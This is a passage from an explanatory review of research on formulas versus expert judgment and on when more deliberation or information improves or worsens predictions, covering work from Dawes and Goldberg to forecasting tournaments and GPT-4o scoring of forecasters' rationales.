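In these data, random weights with the correct signs did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. This weakens the explanation of Goldberg's result that a model keeps an expert's wisdom and removes the errors.

The five rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Both groups of students predicted grades for the same 90 people, and the students weren't experts. The ellipse task was a laboratory exercise. Only the clinicians and the Oregon admissions committee were professionals doing something like their own job, and the committee's .19 comes from only 23 students. The clinicians provide the best professional data. Equal weights gave .34 compared with the clinicians' .28, and fitted weights were far better than either.

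The grades data had 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students per cue, and the fitted rule did slightly worse on new cases than equal weights because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights start to beat equal weights at about 15 or 20 cases per cue, and the psychiatric data had 78 per cue.

### Why equal weights come so close

Suppose three cues don't correlate with one another, and their correlations with the outcome (their validities) are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Put them on a common scale and give them weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. The weighted sum then correlates with the outcome by

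(0.5*w*₁ + 0.3*w*₂ + 0.2*w*₃) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²).

Weights proportional to the validities are best and give √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Equal weights, which use only the direction of each cue, give (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / √3 = 0.58, just 0.04 less. Weights of 2, 3 and 5, with the largest on the weakest cue, still give 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the strongest cue alone.

A weighted sum's accuracy changes little as the weights move away from their best values, which researchers call a flat maximum. This happens because two weighted sums of the same cues tend to make similar predictions. If two rules use the same two unrelated cues, but one gives double weight to the first cue and the other gives double weight to the second, their predictions still correlate .80. The rules agree even more when the cues are positively correlated, as school grades and test scores are.

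Dawes says that people are good at choosing cues and bad at combining them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity were essentially uncorrelated with how long the patients lived. But a regression that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

Equal weights can still fail badly if the direction of a cue is wrong. In the example, subtracting the strongest cue instead of adding it reduces the correlation from 0.58 to exactly zero. Subtracting only the weakest cue reduces it to 0.35.

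Equal weights also do poorly when one cue dominates. With cue validities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, the best weights give a validity of 0.60 and equal weights only 0.40, because two nearly useless cues get two-thirds of the weight. One cue may have dominated in Libby's bankruptcy task, where a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly. That was better than the average loan officer, the average model of an officer, and the fitted linear rules that other researchers had tried on the same task.

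Strong interactions between cues are a problem for any linear rule. A large shoe is good for a large foot and bad for a small one, so no weighted sum of shoe size and foot size can tell whether the shoe fits. Most interactions are milder. In the ellipse experiment, the true value came from multiplying the cues in pairs and adding the products, yet an equally weighted sum of the cues correlated .97 with it. The value always rose with each cue, and a sum captures most of such a pattern. An expert gains much from noticing an interaction only if it reverses, or nearly reverses, the direction of a cue.

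### Random weights against hiring experts

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports a more recent test with professionals and more cases. It used three sets of records on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well the overall ratings and several ways of adding up the seven ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

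They tested two procedures, one that applied the same random positive weights to every candidate and one that drew new random positive weights for each candidate. They repeated each procedure 10,000 times.

| | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
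| One random set for all candidates (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Simple sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best possible weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

All 10,000 consistent random rules beat the experts in both samples at Company B, and 77% did at Company A. The experts' overall ratings at Company B were about as accurate as those from a procedure that picked new random weights for each candidate.

Yu and Kuncel conclude that consistency matters more than the weights. That is right for formulas with positive weights on sensible cues, but it doesn't mean that each expert was wildly inconsistent. Between 23 and 30 assessors shared each set of candidates, so an assessor typically saw about 10. If some assessors were stricter or cared more about leadership, the pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if every assessor was consistent. The experts may also have relied on impressions from outside the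 seven dimensions. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per assessor to separate these possibilities. The experts also deserve some credit for the success of the randomly weighted formulas, which combined the experts' own ratings.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht thinks the method of scoring largely settles who wins. Let *q* again be the share of a group with identical recorded facts for whom the event happens. Stating *q* gives the best average Brier score, and Recht's derivation extends this to any score that researchers average over cases. If *S*(*p*, 1) is the score for predicting *p* when the event happens and *S*(*p*, 0) the score when it doesn't, the group's average score is

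*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0).

The best *p* depends only on *q* and the scoring method, not on any other facts about an individual. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. If the future resembles the past, past frequencies are a good guide to *q*, and a statistical rule wins almost by definition.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that *q* is known, and nobody in these studies knew it. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow 2,097,152 combinations, and he had only 3,000 men, so most combinations matched no one in his files and he couldn't look up *q* for them. Adding up points and asking a psychiatrist were both ways of guessing *q*, and Recht's argument gives no reason why adding up points should be better.

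It also can't account for Dawes's results. Equal weights and random weights both matched or beat the judges, though neither came from counting past outcomes. Nor did the scoring favor formulas over people. A doctor whose estimates came close to *q* would do as well as any formula, and in the review of diagnostic rules many doctors apparently did.

Averaging does explain why inconsistency is costly. Suppose a judge gives different probabilities to people whose records are identical, and the differences have nothing to do with who reoffends. If her forecasts for the group have mean *m* and variance *s*², her average Brier score is

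*q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)² + *s*².

The last term is the amount that scatter adds to the score. Suppose 25% of a group reoffend. A judge who says 5% for half of them and 45% for the other half, for no good reason, is right on average, but she scores 0.2275 instead of the 0.1875 she would get by saying 25% every time. A judge who says 45% every time also scores 0.2275. A formula always has *s*² = 0, so the scoring favors formulas in this respect. How much this matters depends on how erratic people are, which can only be settled with data.

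### When the world changes

So far the comparison has been between the weighted sum and human judgment. Another alternative is a more flexible formula, which can learn curves and interactions from data. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out when the simpler formula should predict better.

Imagine a hospital that develops a formula and a second hospital that adopts it. In both, the outcome depends on a linear part, which is the same everywhere, and a nonlinear part, which may differ. A flexible formula learns both parts at the first hospital. A linear one learns only the linear part. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the patients' recorded facts have the same distribution in both places, the linear formula has the lower squared error at the second hospital whenever

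*A* = ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ₜ⟩ / ‖*g*ₛ‖² < ½.

Here *g*ₛ and *g*ₜ are the nonlinear parts at the first and second hospitals. The numerator is the average of their product, and the denominator is the average of *g*ₛ². Roughly, *A* is how much of the pattern learned at the first hospital still holds at the second.

Suppose the pattern survives at 40% of its original strength. The linear formula leaves the pattern out, so its extra squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, taking the square of the pattern's original size as 1. The flexible formula includes the pattern at full strength, which is too high by 60% of the original, so its extra error is 0.6² = 0.36. If the pattern survives at 70%, the flexible formula has the smaller error, 0.09 against 0.49. Limited data can add to the flexible formula's error, since it often has more to estimate. If its estimation error exceeds the linear formula's by 0.2, the pattern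 must keep more than 60% of its strength, rather than 50%, for the flexible formula to predict better.

This theorem covers one simple setting, and Lin and colleagues are careful to state its limits. A flexible formula should predict better if the nonlinear pattern is stable. A linear formula can still fail if a linear relationship changes, as when a hospital starts recording a symptom differently and the symptom's weight becomes wrong. The theorem also compares only formulas, not human judges. But an expert's feel for unusual combinations presumably faces the same difficulty, because what she learned in one clinic or decade may not hold in another.

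### Noise and wrong weights

The expert's errors in this section come mainly from noise and wrong weights. Noise is variation in her judgments of the same case. An expert has wrong weights when she consistently gives some cues too much weight and others too little. In the lens model equation, noise lowers *R*ₛ and wrong weights lower *G*. Consistently using an interaction between cues also lowers *R*ₛ, because her judgments then depart from her own weighted sum. So to measure noise directly, a researcher has to show her the same case twice.

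Averaging many judgments cancels independent noise but keeps any wrong weights the judges share, so it helps to tell the two apart. In Goldberg's data, the average of 29 clinicians' judgments reached a correlation of .35, up from .28 for a typical individual, but the best linear rule reached .46. Most of the remaining gap must come from something the clinicians had in common, and poor weights are the obvious candidate.

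Thinking longer could reduce noise if people use the extra time to go through the same cues in the same order for every case, or to check their arithmetic. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) raises the possibility that expert judgment is a quick shortcut, about as accurate as a brain can manage in a reasonable time. If so, more time should help. But people could also use the time to build a separate story for each case, which can change the weights they give the cues. Their judgments would then become more like Yu and Kuncel's procedure, which draws new weights for every candidate.

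Wrong weights are harder to correct by thinking. An admissions officer can't learn how well test scores predict grades by thinking about one applicant for another hour, unless she remembers something she already knew. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learned more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome. Seeing only the outcomes, or getting feedback about their own weights, had no clear benefit. Thinking longer doesn't provide this information, and it could make the weights worse if it draws attention to cues that are easy to talk about but predict little.

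The two effects can also offset each other. Suppose deliberation makes the officer from the first example more consistent, raising *R*ₛ from 0.75 to 0.85, but distorts her weights, lowering *G* from 0.9 to 0.8. Her accuracy goes from 0.47 to 0.48, and an experimenter who measured only accuracy would probably report that deliberation made no difference. But averaging several of her judgments would help less than it did before she deliberated, because more of her error would be the same each time. Researchers can check for this in a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how much averaging the answers helps.

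## Experiments in which people think more or learn more and predict worse

Few of the well-known experiments on deliberation change only how much people think. Many give people extra facts, and others direct their thinking, such as by asking them to list reasons for a choice. These changes could have different effects, since a useless fact might make a prediction worse even if ten more minutes of thought would not. The experiments also differ in what they count as a bad prediction. The most useful ones compare predictions with what later happened, while others compare judgments with expert opinion or show only that judgments changed.

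### Useless facts that weaken useful ones

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley asked graduate students in social work how likely an imaginary client was to be a child abuser. Other social work students had judged which facts about him were informative (his stepfather had abused him) and which were not (he managed a hardware store). Kelly recounts in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (2015) that adding uninformative facts to the same informative ones lowered the students' estimates. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

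Because the client was imaginary, nobody could check whether the lower estimates were less accurate. One or two facts about a person are usually weak evidence, so someone who drops from an overconfident 90% to 70% for a bad reason may still end up closer to the truth.

An experiment by James Shanteau in 1975 did have a right answer. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and Box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next, and people estimated the probability that the box was A. The first two beads were white. If the boxes were equally likely to begin with, the correct answer was then

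0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The next two beads were one white and one red, and so were the two after that. A white bead and a red bead together favor neither box, so the correct answer stayed at 84.5%. The average estimate was 69.3% after two beads, 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six. People started too low, and the uninformative beads moved them further from the correct answer. This is what would happen if they averaged the evidence instead of adding it up.

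More careful thought can make dilution stronger. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989) had students predict other students' grades and told some that they would have to justify their predictions. Useless facts influenced those students' predictions more than the others'. They presumably tried to take everything into account, which is a poor strategy when only one or two facts matter.

However, the basic dilution effect is not reliable. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) did not find it in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, a preregistered study in which 796 people predicted a student's grade point average from either useful information alone or useful and useless information together.

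One possible reason is that the dilution effect depends on which useless facts a researcher picks. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue from two experiments that an extra detail matters when it changes how well a person fits a category. Managing a hardware store doesn't fit most people's picture of a child abuser, so it lowers the estimate. A detail that did fit the picture could raise the estimate, even if it was just as useless as evidence.

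Another possible reason is that people assume a researcher wouldn't mention a fact unless it mattered. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to this assumption, which people ordinarily make in conversation. If that is right, dilution should be weaker when people find useless facts on their own than when someone gives them the facts.

Dilution can happen, but its size and even its direction depend on the details. A shift toward the middle makes a prediction worse only if the original judgment wasn't too extreme.

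### Interviews

In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews, in which each interviewer asks whatever they like. One year after graduation, the 50 had done about as well as the students the school had originally preferred, in their studies and with patients. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) mention this case in *Belief in the unstructured interview* as a sign that such interviews add little, then test whether they can make predictions worse.

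In the first study, 76 Carnegie Mellon students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grade point average for one semester. Before they predicted, the researchers showed them the student's earlier average and told them it was the best single predictor. Most of them then predicted a second student's average from background information alone. In the second study, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. The table shows how the predictions correlated with the students' actual grades.

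| | Conducted the interview | Watched a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions after an interview | .31 | .28 |
| Predictions without an interview | .61 | .26 |
| Earlier grades alone | .65 | .37 |

In the first study, people would have done twice as well by ignoring the interview and copying the earlier average. The second study found no harm and no clear benefit from the interview. With both studies combined, predictions were significantly less accurate after an interview.

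This is rare evidence, because the same people predicted real outcomes with and without an interview. But the first study had only seven semester averages to predict, and the second had eight. Earlier grades happened to be a much better guide for the first group than for the second, so replacing a few interviewees could have changed the result. People in the first study also always made the interview prediction first, so some of their improvement without an interview could have come from practice. At best, interviews lower accuracy only under some conditions, probably mainly when people already have one strong cue that an interview can distract them from.

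The studies better support another claim, that people find meaning in worthless answers. Some interviewees secretly answered at random for the second half of the interview. They looked at the first letters of the last two words in each question and said yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet. Interviewers who got these answers rated the interview just as informative as other interviewers did, and their predictions were no less accurate. In the second study, participants learned afterward that half of the recordings contained random answers. Of the 32 who had watched one of those, 19 thought the answers were genuine. When Dana and colleagues described the methods to another 169 students, 57% said they would rather have a random interview than none.

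### Knowing more and feeling surer

The best-known experiment on information and confidence is by Stuart Oskamp (1965). He gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the history of a real patient in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient's behavior and attitudes. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

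They got 26% right after reading the first installment and 28% after reading the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. If they had stated their average confidence on every question, the calibration part of their Brier score, (*p* − *q*)², would have worsened from about 0.005 to about 0.06.

In a study by Paul Slovic, eight horse-racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 races with four different amounts of information. As they got more information, three became less accurate, two became more accurate, and three did not change. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but all eight became more confident. A 2008 paper by Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie found the same pattern when people who knew a lot about college football predicted games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011).

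There is good evidence that confidence can rise without accuracy, from several fields where judgments could be checked against real answers. But these experiments don't show that extra information is usually worthless, and a forecaster who learns something decisive should become more confident. Oskamp's readers barely beat guessing throughout, so the case history may not have contained what they needed.

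In a few cases more information has also lowered accuracy. Kelly describes a 2007 study by Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov in which people predicted the winners of basketball games from the teams' records and half-time scores. People who also saw the teams' names did worse. They gave weight to the teams' reputations, which help to predict results but added nothing to the record and the score.

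Evidence on whether long-term knowledge of a subject improves prediction is mixed. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter from a book on predicting college basketball tournaments, describes research by Tina Kiesler and colleagues in which fans took a 25-question test and then picked winners. Accuracy rose with knowledge up to a point and then fell, and the most knowledgeable fans picked worst. They seemed to rely on specific facts about the teams and neglect the teams' past results. But González-Vallejo and Phillips (2010), in *Predicting soccer matches*, reanalyzed data from two experiments and found that people who rated themselves as more expert were somewhat more accurate. Self-rated expertise accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy in one experiment and 1% in the other. Neither result is strong evidence about the effects of deliberation, because both studies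 compared people who already differed in expertise.

### Predicting the details first

Kelly's own research comes closest to separating the amount of thought from its content. She and Joseph Simmons ran 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional sports games. Some people only picked the winner of each game. Others predicted a more detailed outcome, such as the final score, and in most experiments then picked the winner separately.

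She scored a pick as "wise" if it matched the betting market's favorite, whether or not that team won. The favorites won only 57.7% of the games, so detecting a small difference by scoring picks on results would have required far more games.

| What people predicted before the winner | Wise picks | Wise picks by people who predicted only the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Final score (19 experiments) | 63.0% | 65.5% |
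| Another relevant detail, such as the number of hits (6 experiments) | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| An irrelevant detail, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena (5 experiments) | 71.0% | 71.2% |

Predicting a relevant detail made people slightly worse at picking winners. Predicting an irrelevant detail took just as much typing and made no significant difference, so fatigue and confusion are poor explanations. Kelly found that people who had predicted relevant details gave less weight to useful information about the teams, which in lens model terms means their weights were worse (a lower *G*).

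To test whether thinking harder was the cause, Kelly raised the bonus for a correct pick from 5 cents to 20 or 25 cents on half of the games in three experiments. People said they thought harder about those games, but the share of wise picks barely changed. It was 70.0% with the large bonus and 70.1% with the small one among those who only picked winners, and 69.2% and 68.7% among those who also predicted scores. People who reported thinking harder made slightly more wise picks overall. The larger bonus raised reported effort only slightly, though, from 5.44 to 5.80 on the rating scale among those who only picked winners, so a much larger increase in effort might have had some effect.

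The harm from predicting relevant details is well supported by many consistent experiments (for scores, 17 of the 19 found an effect in the same direction), but it is very small. If the affected games were typical, choosing the favorite 2.5 percentage points less often would lower actual accuracy by about 0.025 × (0.577 − 0.423), or 0.4 percentage points, which a bettor would need thousands of games to notice.

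### Giving reasons for a choice

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and rate them. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of .55 with the rankings of trained tasters at the magazine *Consumer Reports*, compared with .11 for those who gave reasons. In a second experiment, students who analyzed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated highly.

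Wilson and Schooler think that people write down the reasons that come to mind most easily and are easiest to put into words, then change their opinion to match, and the results fit that explanation. But a student who disagrees with professional tasters about jam isn't wrong in the way that someone who predicts the wrong winner of a game is. The experiments show that giving reasons can change preferences, but they provide little evidence about whether it harms predictions.

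Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to pick the winners of an eight-game round in the American college championship, in 1995 and 1996. One group had to analyze each game and list three reasons, while the other had to go with its gut feeling and avoid analysis. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* reports that the group that listed reasons got 65.2% right and the group that went by gut feeling got 70.4%. Picking the betting market's favorites would have got 78.1%.

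In an eight-game round, the gap between the two groups is about 0.4 of a game per person. With so few games, one or two surprising results could have produced it. For example, if thinking about reasons led people to pick more of the plausible underdogs, their accuracy would have depended on how many favorites won that year.

Later attempts to repeat the result failed. *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts* (Langbehn, 2023) reports five experiments that found no sign that gut feeling produced more accurate forecasts than reasoned analysis. Analysis didn't improve the forecasts either. Langbehn suggests that gut feeling may help only with subjective matters, such as how satisfied people are with a choice afterward.

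The claim that giving reasons harms predictions with a real outcome is doubtful. Only one study, which used very few games, supports it, while five experiments found no such harm. Langbehn's master's thesis doesn't settle the question, but Kelly's experiments with larger bonuses also found no harm from trying harder.

### Explaining how something could happen

People who explain a possible event tend to judge it more likely afterward. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people the case history of a real patient and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. They rated that event as more likely, even when they knew from the start that the researchers didn't know whether it had happened. Imagining an event can have the same effect. Before the 1976 U.S. presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter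 winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group was then more likely to expect the result it had imagined.

When a researcher randomly chooses which outcome people explain, the choice gives them no information about which outcome will occur. Any resulting shift in their forecasts therefore adds error on average, as much as random noise of the same size would. If half of them explain why the event would happen and half explain why it would not, and each explanation moves a forecast ten percentage points toward the outcome explained, the average Brier score rises by 0.1² = 0.01. That increase is small, but people who choose for themselves what to explain may do worse. They will usually explain the outcome they already expect, and if they were already overconfident, the shift makes them more so.

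Experts can also predict worse after thinking more. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries' futures. Afterward, their probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes often added up to well over 100%, so at least some of them had to be too high. Each scenario seemed more plausible to the experts as they filled in its details, but they did not lower the probabilities of the others to compensate. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, although foxes were generally the better forecasters in his research. Their open-mindedness probably made it easier for them to imagine how almost anything could happen.

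There is good evidence that people judge an outcome more likely after explaining it. This can make their forecasts worse, depending on what else they consider, but in one experiment a different kind of explanation helped.

### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right.

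In the first experiment, 73 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. They then answered another ten after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, spending about three minutes on each question. Listing reasons on both sides clearly reduced their overconfidence. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they called at least 90% certain.

That improvement could have come from working harder, so the second experiment tested whether the kind of reason mattered. After choosing an answer, 66 people wrote one reason in favor of it, another 66 wrote one reason against it, and 68 wrote one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, while writing a reason in favor had no effect. Writing one of each improved it slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

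Koriat and colleagues think that people already come up with supporting reasons when they decide how confident to be, so asking for one adds nothing. Their other data fit this explanation. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of their reasons. Their confidence correlated .66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and zero with the strength of reasons for the other answer. People also found it hard to produce contradicting reasons. The researchers excluded 11 people who were supposed to write reasons against their answer but wrote mostly reasons for it, though the result held with those people included.

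The failure of the group that wrote one reason for and one against is harder to explain. Their reason against was often weak and merely qualified their reason in favor, so it may have done little to offset the argument they had just made.

The benefit of looking for contrary reasons seems to depend on a serious search for them, and it was small in absolute terms. Across all three groups, the calibration part of the Brier score fell from about 0.015 to about 0.011, although the group that wrote only reasons against would have improved by more than this average. The questions were also about facts that people might half remember, rather than future events. Still, the experiment is important because writing down a reason either helped or did nothing, depending on which side the reason was on, so no general rule about "more thought" could cover both results.

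### Faces, letter patterns and unconscious thought

Some of the most quoted evidence against deliberation is about memory, not prediction. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, then had some of them describe the robber's face. Later, 38% of those who had described him picked him out of a lineup, compared with 64% of those who had not. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

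Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in more than 30 laboratories. When people described the robber straight after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later, describing him lowered correct identifications by about 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes and described him just before the lineup, the drop was about 16 points. So the effect is real, but its size depends on timing, and even the larger drop is well below the original 26 points.

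*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reviews other cases in which thinking in words seems to make people perform worse, and also tests language models on versions of these tasks. In one, people see strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern. They can often recognize new strings that fit the pattern without being able to state it, and in some studies but not others, telling them to look for a rule made them worse at recognizing these strings. In another, people learn categories that follow a simple rule with a few exceptions. Those who had to explain each example learned more slowly, apparently because explaining made them look for a rule without exceptions.

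Both might apply to some predictions. A doctor may recognize a dangerous case without being able to say why, and a forecaster may stick to a simple rule despite its exceptions. But these tasks involve stable patterns that people can learn from examples, whereas forecasters have much less to learn from when they predict an election or a basketball game. Liu and colleagues also point out that verbal thinking very often helps, for example when the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

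One bold claim against deliberation is that people decide better after a distraction than after careful thought, because the unconscious mind is better at weighing complicated information. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2009) tested this with soccer predictions in two experiments, with 352 and 116 people. One group predicted match results within 20 seconds of seeing the teams. A second group thought about the matches for two more minutes before predicting, and a third spent those two minutes on a demanding memory task. Among people who rated themselves as more expert, those who had done the memory task appeared to predict best.

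González-Vallejo and Phillips obtained the data and found that this result depended on where the researchers had divided experts from non-experts. They tried ten other dividing lines, five in each experiment, and none reproduced it. An analysis that used the full range of expertise ratings did not reproduce it either. Once they took expertise into account, whether someone had thought carefully, answered quickly or been distracted explained almost none of the differences in accuracy.

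Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) then combined the published experiments on unconscious thought, most of which were about choices such as which car to buy, and ran a large replication with 399 people. The replication found no advantage for distraction, and the earlier positive results came mainly from small studies. Unconscious thought is therefore the most doubtful of the supposed reasons to avoid deliberating. But the soccer data don't favor careful thought either, since people who answered within 20 seconds predicted about as well as those who had two extra minutes to think.

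## Field records in which human deliberation helps

In most laboratory experiments on deliberation, people have a few minutes to answer a question they can't look up. Working forecasters may spend weeks on a question, search for evidence, talk to colleagues and change their minds. Their records show several ways thinking helps, although the longest record of political experts is discouraging.

### Political experts and simple extrapolation

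For about twenty years, Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's defense spending rising, falling or staying about the same. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts did about as well as someone who gave every option the same probability. Well-informed people from outside a field predicted almost as well as its specialists. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat most of the experts, and formal statistical models beat even the best group of experts, whom Tetlock called foxes.

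Tetlock's study, like the earlier contests between experts and formulas, did not vary how long anyone thought. Many of its questions were also about events years away, so experts may have had little to reason from.

### Training and teamwork

In forecasting tournaments, everyone answers the same questions and receives a score, so the results can show which people, teams or algorithms predict better on which topics (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). From 2011 to 2015, the U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a tournament on world politics. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time.

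*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning team ran during the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not. One 45-minute course, on probability, taught people to look for comparison cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Another taught them to imagine more possible futures while keeping the total probability at 100%, which Tetlock's specialists had failed to do in his scenario exercises. Both courses improved accuracy in the first year, but the probability course improved it more.

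The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. Mellers and colleagues used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2 and, for a yes-or-no question, is twice the usual figure.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
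| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of the first year's best forecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved (lowered) the scores of people working alone by 0.02 to 0.04. Joining a team lowered untrained people's scores by 0.07 to 0.10. Random assignment makes it likely that training and teamwork caused these improvements, but the team effect doesn't come from discussion alone, because team members also shared news articles and received extra instruction in working together.

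Seeing other people's forecasts may also account for some of the benefit. In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts. Among untrained people, this group scored 0.30 in the last week, compared with 0.31 for those fully alone and 0.22 for teams. Among people with probability training, it scored 0.23, compared with 0.29 for those fully alone and 0.19 for teams, so for trained people, seeing others' forecasts seems to have provided over half of the teams' advantage.

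Good methods can still produce bad scores on single questions. On one question, forecasters estimated the probability that a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

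### Updating and the best forecasters

After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. If these people had merely been lucky, their results should have fallen back toward the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports no such fall for two years in a row. Some people are therefore skilled at forecasting politics, at least over a few months. It is unclear how much working in elite teams improved their accuracy, because the researchers had selected the members for past accuracy.

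Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Nobody randomly assigned people to update more often, so this difference doesn't show that frequent updating made superforecasters more accurate. Part of the benefit of updating surely comes from fresher news. Even untrained people working alone had much better scores in a question's last week than in its first, and someone who never returns to a question keeps an outdated forecast.

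Updating is also a habit of people who would forecast well without it. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that people who typically revised in small steps were more accurate on the first forecast they explained for each question, which later revisions can't have improved. The correlation was only .13, but previous accuracy was no better at predicting how accurate these forecasts were.

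The evidence for the other traits of good forecasters is also correlational. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness among the main predictors of accuracy, based on 743 participants and 199 events. An organization could use these traits to choose forecasters, but the correlations don't show that making someone more open-minded would improve their forecasts.

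### What accurate forecasters write

Many forecasters in the tournament explained their probabilities in writing. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o check 55,463 of these rationales for sixty patterns of reasoning, and they then combined the results into one quality score. The median rationale was 35 words long. About 77% contained causal reasoning, but only 19% contained statistical reasoning, such as working out a base rate from comparison cases.

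Accurate forecasters tended to cite concrete facts, pay attention to timing, and give probabilities that matched their arguments. Less accurate ones more often relied on gut feeling, oversimplified, or considered only the case they were forecasting. Ratings from an older program that detected the use of comparison cases also correlated positively with forecasters' accuracy, at .28.

A rationale's quality is too weak a predictor of accuracy to be used case by case. The quality score correlated only .19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, measured against the median of recent forecasts on the same question. If both followed bell curves, choosing the forecast with the higher-scoring rationale would pick the more accurate of two about 56% of the time. A forecaster's average score for a season correlated .51 with that person's accuracy. Under the same assumption, choosing the forecaster with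 the higher average would pick the more accurate of two about 67% of the time.

Luck explains much of the difference. A perfectly judged forecast of 10% looks bad one time in ten, and averaging over many questions removes much of that scatter. Accuracy also rose steeply with the quality score across the worst third of rationales and then almost leveled off, so the score was more useful for filtering out poor forecasts than for finding the best ones.

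In this tournament, human readers' ratings of rationales correlated .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with .23 for the quality score on the same rationales. The readers strongly favored long explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability, which is itself a warning sign when extreme, and the human raters did not. On a separate set of questions from 2025, human ratings correlated slightly better with the accuracy of single forecasts than the score did (.19 versus .16).

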